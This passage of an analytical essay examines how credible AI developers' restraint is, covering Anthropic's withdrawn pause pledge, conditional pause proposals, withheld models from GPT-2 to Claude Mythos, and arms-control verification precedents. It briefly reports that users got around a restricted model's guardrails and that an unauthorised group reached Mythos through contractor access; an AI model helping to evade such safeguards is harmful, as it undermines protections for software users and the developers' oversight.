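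Khlaaf attributes both the promise and its withdrawal to self-interest. This account is consistent but hard to test, because self-interest could also explain why a company would keep the promise, to protect its brand. Anthropic argues that a sincere company would have withdrawn it too. According to Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

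Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but ended up mildly in favour. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and invoke the exception when pausing became inconvenient, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still thought the change made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a published report admitting high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect.

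Observers can also read the withdrawal as weakness without assuming a hidden motive. Anthropic itself said that it could not meet the higher requirements alone. A company that withdraws a pledge because it can't keep it alone may be sincere about the danger, but rivals can no longer count on it to stop.

The leading rival laboratories had no obvious reason to object when Anthropic withdrew its promise. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. If rivals already believed this, the promise had done little to reassure them.

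### The penalty that followed

The people with formal power over the policy approved the change rather than punishing it, and the board did so unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of *Time*'s report.

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for revising its policy either. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, by an engineer who had recommended the company to others, compares the policy's history with the company's valuations. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in a funding round that closed on 12 February 2026, twelve days before the revision, and at $965 billion in the next round, on 28 May. On 1 June it confirmed that it had filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. The valuation might have risen even faster without the revision, so this doesn't prove that there was no penalty. But investors may well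 have preferred a company that could not be obliged to stop work. If so, they rewarded a change that another audience wanted to punish, and a promise constrains a company only if the punishment for withdrawing it is larger than the reward.

The engineer felt betrayed and regretted vouching for the company. Williams and Freund also describe people who lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because they had believed the pause promise was binding and the company had not corrected them. This loss of trust apparently hurt Anthropic much less than a pause would have.

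The old promise might have begun to matter within the year. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The old policy had a similar threshold, and would have required either much stronger safeguards or a pause once a model reached it. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans at that point to log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report on the results. It nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models later that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently hold back without having promised to, but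 its rivals then have no advance notice to help them plan.

### A refusal in the same weeks

While Anthropic was loosening its pledge on development, it was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be designated as one, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In June the government directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how it uses their technology. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still fighting in court in July.

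Observers could therefore cite Anthropic as a company that gave up one principle under competitive pressure and kept another even when doing so hurt it. Khlaaf's phrase "open for business" fits poorly with the refusal, but the refusal concerned what a customer may do with finished models. A company can be firm about that while training its next model as fast as it can.

### Promises that depend on rivals

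On 4 June 2026, three days after Anthropic confirmed its draft filing, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, published "When AI Builds Itself". They argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and that the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American quoted them. Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware headlined its account of this condition "No, you hang up first". That September, Sam Altman discussed a similar pause, coordinated with rivals, with OpenAI staff.

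Critics call a pledge to stop if every other developer stops cheap talk. The engineer at Tech Trenches described it as one "that never has to be kept", because some laboratory will always decline. The expected cost of the pledge depends on how likely the others are to stop. Suppose an opportunist values being believed at $100 million and would lose $500 million if everyone stopped. If there is a 2% chance that the others will stop, the pledge costs the opportunist $10 million on average, so it will make the pledge. If the chance is 40%, the average cost is $200 million, so it won't. With these figures, the pledge helps observers tell opportunists from other developers only if the chance is above 20% and developers expect to be held to their word.

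One argument for conditional pledges is that they let a developer show, at little risk, that it is willing to stop. The pledge lapses if the other side keeps racing, which removes the risk that deterred many benign players in Yoder and Haynes' experiment from taking a large first step. If several developers make such pledges, they learn that a joint stop may be possible, which they could not learn by watching each other race.

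In that game, if outsiders can verify that everyone has stopped, a hostile player can no longer claim to cooperate while secretly defecting. It has to choose between mutual cooperation, worth 1 to it, and mutual defection, worth 0, so it will accept the joint stop too. The pledge therefore does not show who is benign, but nobody needs to know that if verification is reliable. A developer that expects to win an unrestricted race has the most reason to refuse, and observers would learn more from its refusal than from the others' promises.

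The reply works only if the condition could be met. If two developers each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their promises. To prevent this, the promises need a date, a list of who must take part and an agreed test of whether they have. Anthropic's remaining conditional commitments have none of these. They depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, which Anthropic will assess itself, though it admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

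A better test of the developer is whether it puts effort or resources into bringing about the condition it set. Applying this test in March 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seemed to lag behind. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and described the voluntary steps Anthropic was already taking towards them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This is some evidence that the condition was not just an excuse.

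A company can gain from the rules it asks for, so asking for them doesn't settle its motive. A Miami Herald columnist who read the June essay beside the share-sale notice found the pair "less a contradiction than a strategy", arguing that a company can believe in the danger and also notice that a pause favours whoever defines a responsible one. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, expected readers to interpret the essay according to what they already thought of Anthropic. Because rivals were so unlikely to stop, the pledge itself gave readers little reason to change their minds.

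### What the next promise is worth

How much a withdrawn pledge should lower an observer's trust in the developer depends on what the observer believed before. Someone who always expected Anthropic to revise its promise once it became a burden learned very little when the company did so in February 2026. But an observer who thought Anthropic would stop regardless of what its rivals did should revise that belief sharply and trust the company's next promise less, because the same board can amend that one too.

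Anthropic limited the damage by changing the text openly, before the hardest requirements applied, and publishing its reasons. Had it been caught secretly breaking its pledge, it would have shown that its statements about its own conduct were unreliable. Rivals can still expect Anthropic to tell them when a promise changes, which is useful to them even if they no longer expect the company to stop.

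Keeping smaller promises may restore some trust. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. It reached that goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is good evidence that the company works towards its published goals. But the goal didn't require Anthropic to give up a lead, so reaching it is weak evidence that the company would do so.

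Anthropic's revision also made other developers' pledges less credible, even those left unchanged, because it showed how little a developer loses by abandoning one. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding any transparency in return. Such pledges still have some credibility, because six months after Anthropic's revision, OpenAI slowed work on Astra when its own framework required it.

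A developer that wants observers to trust its pledge more than they now trust promises like those made in 2023 would have to make the pledge harder to amend, perhaps by giving a year's notice of changes or letting an outside body veto them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires neither. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect.

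## Models held back from release and the suspicion of marketing

A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales immediately, whereas one that makes a pledge gives up little until it has to act on it. The developer withholding a model also has to explain why, and usually does so by describing the model as extraordinarily capable. Customers and investors can read that description as a product announcement.

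In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that observers give a motive less weight when another motive would also explain the act, which he called discounting. A customer learns little from a shop assistant who praises a coat, because the assistant may just want to sell it. Kelley also described augmentation, in which observers give a motive more weight because the person made a sacrifice to act on it. An assistant who mentions that the coat is cheaper across the road is easy to believe. Holding back a model can prompt both responses, because the developer loses sales but gains attention.

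Discounting also follows from Bayes' rule. In the earlier worked example, strategy replaced sincerity as the most likely explanation when a strategic developer's chance of holding back rose from 0.1 to 0.5. That chance could rise if the developer gave up little by holding back, or if it expected a week of headlines.

| Chance that a strategic developer holds back | Sincere | Weak | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
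| Belief before any hold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Even at 0.5, the observer trusts the developer slightly more than before the hold. With these figures, a hold lowers trust only if the strategic developer's chance of holding is above 0.825, compared with 0.6 for a sincere one. Someone who takes a hold as proof of marketing, rather than just discounting it, must therefore think that strategic developers are more likely to withhold models than sincere ones are.

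### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, fearing that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called this an experiment and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong and that other researchers could reproduce the model.

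OpenAI stood to gain attention. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, emailed journalists to explain the decision before the announcement, which led to a burst of stories that day about an AI too dangerous to release. The company was also about to look for money. It created a profit-making arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

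CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* recalls that many machine learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

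The researchers were suspicious largely because they did not think the model was exceptional. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher who wrote *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (available through Zeus News), considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two. If he was right, withholding it would protect nobody, which left publicity as the obvious explanation. Lipton still found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried when they saw the fake articles their model could write, but he also thought they had a history of using their blog to get news coverage for immature work.

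In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the methods behind such models, estimated that renting the hardware to train a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He assumed that the training would take 80 graphics chips for a month. Withholding the model would therefore give society a couple of months to prepare, which Howard thought worthwhile. However, it would keep the model from small organisations that might build defences, but not from a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign.

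OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary of its interim report. OpenAI's researchers and their partners reported minimal evidence of misuse in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). They found people discussing misuse in online forums, but these people showed little technical understanding. The researchers believed media attention after the launch had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning had apparently created some of the interest it was worried about.

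The largest model's text was also only slightly more credible than that of the model before it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that readers in a Cornell University survey gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the model OpenAI had released in August. Other developers had published larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

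This record suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, or at least the danger of misuse by amateurs. The researchers could not observe what governments did with the model. The record does not show that OpenAI was pretending to be concerned. It had received wide press coverage by the evening of 14 February, and if it had wanted only publicity, it would have had little reason to spend nine months on partnerships and misuse studies.

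Some other developers also followed OpenAI's example. Solaiman and colleagues report that researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in steps, and that the company Hugging Face kept some internal models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. A separate group of students published their copy, partly to show that the model could be replicated. Holding a model back sacrificed little revenue at the time, because few companies were earning much from language models.

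### LaMDA, 2021 to 2022

Google presented LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. The company said such models could repeat biases, hateful speech and false information from their training text, and it was still working on these problems. In August 2022 it began a small trial that let selected users try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

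Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could mean fewer people saw them. A false or offensive answer would also hurt Google more than it would hurt a start-up. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had given staff this reason for moving more conservatively than a small company would.

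Few people accused Google of marketing, because it had presented LaMDA as unfinished rather than frighteningly powerful. The best-known claim about the model came from a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, who said in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and millions of people began to use it, commentators came to see Google as a slow incumbent that had missed its chance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left in 2021 after the company declined to release their chatbot. In February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which used a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a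 day.

Google had the technology, and observers who thought it was holding back because its technology was weak were wrong. The advertisement showed that its stated worry about false answers was justified. But Google set that worry aside within about ten weeks of a rival's success. Its caution had depended partly on having no competitor to fear, and a rival that expected the caution to last would have been mistaken.

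### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. The company disclosed the decision in March 2023, the month it began to sell access. It said it had withheld the model to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities by demonstrating them, and that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had since narrowed.

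That October, a CSET brief on costly signals by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner included a case study of how companies release language models. They counted Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an instalment cost, and argued that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

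Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to her that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising a competitor's. Altman emailed colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and he considered it dangerous while American regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. The disagreement became part of a larger conflict in which the board dismissed Altman that month. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

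Altman had a point about her position, since outsiders were bound to read a director's comparison as inside knowledge. His reaction also shows a difficulty with reassurance that the formal models leave out. When people praise one company for holding back, they imply that its rivals were reckless, so a rival may treat the restraint as an attack on its reputation instead of an invitation to slow down.

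The main argument against the CSET reading is that delaying Claude did not prevent a race. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic and told employees to launch one within weeks. If this is right, Anthropic's hold left OpenAI under competitive pressure, with no public commitment to reassure it. A secret hold is a poor signal in any case, because nobody can respond to restraint they haven't been told about.

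Anthropic's defenders reply that OpenAI, not Anthropic, chose to release ChatGPT, and that launching Claude publicly would have caused more excitement and imitation than a rumour did. This is probably true, and it supports the view that the delay was considerate. But that view is a weaker claim than CSET's, which was about what others learned from the delay.

The delay is fairly good evidence against a marketing motive, since Anthropic kept quiet about it for most of a year. It does less to rule out that Anthropic held back out of weakness, because the company was young, with few staff and no product business. The delay was also a poor guide to Anthropic's later conduct. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 and presented it as better than OpenAI's best model on common tests. This surprised people who had taken the delay for a policy of never leading the race, though Anthropic had published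 no such promise.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash, enter or take over a system. It did not plan to release the model to the general public. Instead, it gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

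Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic only the price of the computing, presumably less than their list price, and introduced some of the world's largest software buyers to a product. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic was also approaching a sale of shares, and Tech Trenches mentions an analysis that treated the warning as a way to raise the company's valuation before the sale.

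Opinion on the restriction divided quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted it on the day of the launch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) quoted an unnamed industry figure who had used the model through Glasswing. This person said that some of the public statements were exaggerated and that Mythos was "just a model that can do coding tasks better" than earlier ones, and thought Anthropic was presenting itself as the one company that could be trusted with a frightening technology.

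The complaint about manual reviews was reasonable in April, but people had checked far more of the findings by late May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives these figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity that Mythos found | 23,019 |
| Flaws that Mythos itself rated high or critical | 6,202 |
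| Of those, flaws that people had carefully assessed | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Of those reported, flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, and Anthropic did the rest. They found that 90.6% of the flaws they assessed were real but only 62.4% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Even so, if the rest of the list is similar, it contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so "thousands" was a fair description.

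The partners reported finding more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software. Anthropic compiled that total, and outsiders cannot audit most of it. Some partners gave more specific results. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's previous model. Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser, though some of the increase could reflect a more thorough search.

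Independent testers also found a large improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. XBOW, a security company, called Mythos a significant advance over every existing model in its test of attacks on websites. The industry figure may still be right on the narrower point that nobody could simply order Mythos to break into critical systems, because a simulation may be much easier to attack than a well-defended company.

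These results rebut the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't settle its motive, since a true claim is better advertising than a false one, but they should still shift an observer somewhat toward believing it sincere, because an opportunist is more likely to exaggerate. The observer described earlier ended with beliefs of 0.38 that the developer was sincere, 0.19 that it was weak and 0.43 that it was strategic. Suppose outside testers would confirm the danger with probability 0.8 if the developer is sincere, 0.3 if it is weak and 0.4 if it is strategic. After confirmation, the beliefs become 0.57, 0.11 and 0.32, so the observer again considers sincerity the most likely explanation.

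Other events count against Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of the announcement. Anthropic therefore held the model less securely than its own warnings implied it should. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such models. Less than three weeks later it offered the public Fable 5, a restricted version. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by an analyst who found the cautious roll-out justified, reports that users apparently got around Fable 5's guardrails shortly after release. The Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using it but withdrew the order within three weeks, according to Chatham House.

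Anthropic either finished the safeguards very quickly or accepted weaker ones than it had said it needed. Anyone who had taken the May statement as a firm condition had reason to be disappointed.

OpenAI nonetheless adopted a similar arrangement. In September it said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI may have concluded that the danger was real, or it may have noticed that restricting access had not hurt Anthropic's business.

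### A discovery announced without its method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly stated that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. In the statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that they would move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

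By then, the public had spent several days guessing. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster switch to the new standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom officials or companies had briefed, called the findings a "big deal". In a post he later deleted, he suggested that they were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method. Cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion within 24 hours. Sabin (2026) warned in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that fewer people might believe the next alarm, even if it was justified.

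*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described the disclosure as messy and confusing. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses broke any cryptographic standard or only made one less secure than experts had assumed, so people speculated online. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that an American official tried to calm people by telling reporters that bank accounts were not being drained and that the world was not ending.

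Yet the discovery itself was hard to dismiss as marketing, because a foreign government agency had vouched for it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The companies' plans to replace cryptography years early also suggest that the discovery was more than marketing, since the expense would be wasted if the weaknesses were trivial.

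In July, Anthropic had also published details of two other cryptographic attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. A developer that publishes harmless attacks and withholds potentially harmful ones is at least following the same rule a sincere developer would.

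Publishing also lets outsiders check the findings. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify, because even when a computer has checked a proof, experts have to examine whether it proves the right statement. Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December findings.

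Observers have an unusual reason to discount this restraint, because the companies may not have acted entirely on their own. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Axios reporting that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. If the government wanted silence, the companies' silence is weaker evidence of their own caution. While withholding the results, the companies also used the statement to defend further research, arguing that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

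### What made a hold look less like advertising

Evidence from people who had nothing to sell made a decision to withhold a model more credible than the developer's own warnings did. Sample texts from GPT-2 impressed the public, but specialists could see that the method was ordinary. Mozilla's patches and the British agency's confirmation were harder to dismiss. In April, Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many unfixed flaws, as a partial substitute for disclosing them immediately. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can practically recover the text from it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. The December statement included nothing similar.

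A hold was also easier to believe when the delay had a definite use. Software maintainers can repair a flaw before attackers exploit it only if the attackers don't yet have the tool that finds it. Each serious flaw that Mythos discovers takes about two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. OpenAI wanted the GPT-2 delay mainly for discussion and study, and a sceptic can say that people could have discussed the model after its release. Anthropic tied the public release of Mythos to safeguards that only Anthropic could judge. Its case would have been stronger if it had tied the release to a number of completed patches.

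Keeping quiet about a held model removes the suspicion of marketing, but Google said little about danger and acquired a reputation for slowness, and Anthropic's silence about the first Claude left rivals with only rumours. A developer that wants to influence its rivals has to announce the hold and must accept some publicity. It can make that publicity less flattering by including unfavourable figures, as Anthropic did when it reported that more than a third of the flaws Mythos rated as serious were less serious or not real.

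Glasswing's commercial terms made it hard to distinguish from an exclusive product launch, because it gave early access to large companies that Anthropic hoped would become paying customers. If Anthropic had charged partners nothing during the hold and given access to maintainers who could never have afforded the model, it would have gained less from the restriction, and observers would have had less reason to discount its stated fear.

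## Restraint that outsiders cannot check

A developer that withholds a finished model can let outsiders test it, but one that stops training has nothing similar to show them, and they cannot enter its buildings to confirm that no training is happening. 刘 quoted commenters who complained that OpenAI's safety work during the August pause was close to a black box.

If less able applicants in Spence's model could forge degrees perfectly, employers would have to ignore degrees. A real pause can fail as a signal for the same reason. An opportunist can announce a pause, keep training in secret and avoid the losses that were supposed to deter it.

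Only the risk of exposure deters a fake pause. Suppose being believed is worth B to the opportunist, exposure would cost it L, and the probability of exposure is q. On average, faking gains it (1 − q)B and loses it qL, so it will not fake a pause if q is greater than B/(B + L). If B is $100 million, as earlier, and L is $900 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill, the chance of exposure has to exceed 10%. If rivals would stop too, which raised B to $500 million in the earlier example, the chance has to exceed about 36%. Imperfect checks can therefore work, but they have to improve as the gain from faking grows.

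### Why an absence is hard to prove

No single observation can prove that a country has no weapon, although one filled warhead would prove that it has one. An observer who thinks a secret programme is as likely as not, and that a search would find it half the time, should still give it a one-in-three chance after the search finds nothing. An observer who began 90% sure that the programme existed would still be 82% sure. Someone who thinks the other side is very good at hiding things will expect searches to fail, and so will learn almost nothing from a search that finds nothing.

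Nuclear inspectors check that a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items exist, and that it is complete, meaning that there are no others. Completeness is much harder to check, unless the inspectors can work out how much could have been produced. If a factory could have made at most 100 kilograms of a material and the inspectors can weigh 100 kilograms, they know that none is hidden. Whether outsiders could make this calculation mattered a great deal in three cases of disarmament.

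### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. The United States then destroyed its stockpiles and converted its laboratories and factories. It had selfish reasons for this. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued in a memorandum to Henry Kissinger that an American programme would pioneer methods that other states could copy.

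Soviet observers could see a fair amount. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Petrovsky complained the visit was superficial. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg later interviewed scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories. All of them had attended briefings where the KGB, the security service, said that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In the usual version of this story, the US government had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, so a tour of empty government buildings could not disprove it.

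American intelligence made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that after Nixon's announcement the FBI and the Army used a double agent to claim that a covert offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish", while Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

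At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme, based on the new methods of genetic engineering. A few months later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them. The two superpowers had removed on-site inspection from the British draft of the treaty. The Soviet programme eventually employed about 60,000 people. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), its former deputy head describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax.

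The evidence is mixed on whether the Soviet Union expanded its germ warfare programme because it thought Nixon was lying. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so, and the American deception may have caused a massive expansion of the anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 don't mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. A stronger objection is that Garthoff found a reference to a secret Soviet decree calling for preparations to match the American programme. The decree dates from August 1967, more than two years before Nixon renounced the American programme.

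Zilinskas puts more weight on lobbying inside the Soviet state. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for modern biology, which the Soviet Union had neglected for decades, and saw that the leadership would sooner pay for weapons than for medicine. His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing weapons programme and had to defend it against officials who thought it useless in a nuclear age. Nixon's decision may have helped those officials, since the Americans had concluded that the weapons lacked military value. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and moved the work elsewhere, a claim his critics could not easily have disproved.

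Soviet leaders may instead have believed Nixon. If the Americans had stopped, the Soviet Union could have a monopoly, and nobody would be preparing defences against its new weapons. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, came to think that the most senior officials had known the truth, because Soviet intelligence was good and had never produced real evidence of an American programme. His guesses about the leadership deserve some caution. He thought the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, knew nothing of orders to step up production, but documents published by the National Security Archive show Shevardnadze discussing how to conceal the programme.

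The expansion is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, because they had a reason to expand whether or not they believed Nixon. Lobbying and the attraction of a secret advantage probably explain most of the expansion, and distrust gave the lobbyists a useful argument. Thorough inspection of American universities and companies would have taken that argument away from Smirnov. But it would not have made a monopoly less tempting, and might have made it more so.

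A delegation that included Alibek inspected American sites suspected of weapons work in December 1991. His superior had told him to bring back evidence of weapons whatever he saw, but he found none.

### Iraq destroys its weapons without witnesses, 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Unlike the United States in 1969, Iraq was obliged to disarm, but it chose to do much of the work alone. It declared some weapons in April 1991 and hid others. That summer, as inspectors became more intrusive, it secretly destroyed most of what it had hidden, without inspectors present or adequate records.

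Iraq then changed its story several times. In March 1992 it admitted that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions on its own. Until July 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological programme, and it admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed everything. He was largely right, but the government had lied to the same inspectors for four years.

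Inspectors could dig up bomb fragments but couldn't tell from them how many bombs Iraq had made, and nobody could measure liquid that had soaked into the ground years before. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that he had seen no convincing evidence of the destruction. Blix left open whether any of the anthrax remained, but the American and British governments assumed that Iraq was hiding it and took Iraq's evasions as a sign of this.

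Saddam Hussein was hiding Iraq's weakness. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering how vulnerable Iraq was than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out. He needed to convince other governments that he had disarmed while keeping Iran in doubt.

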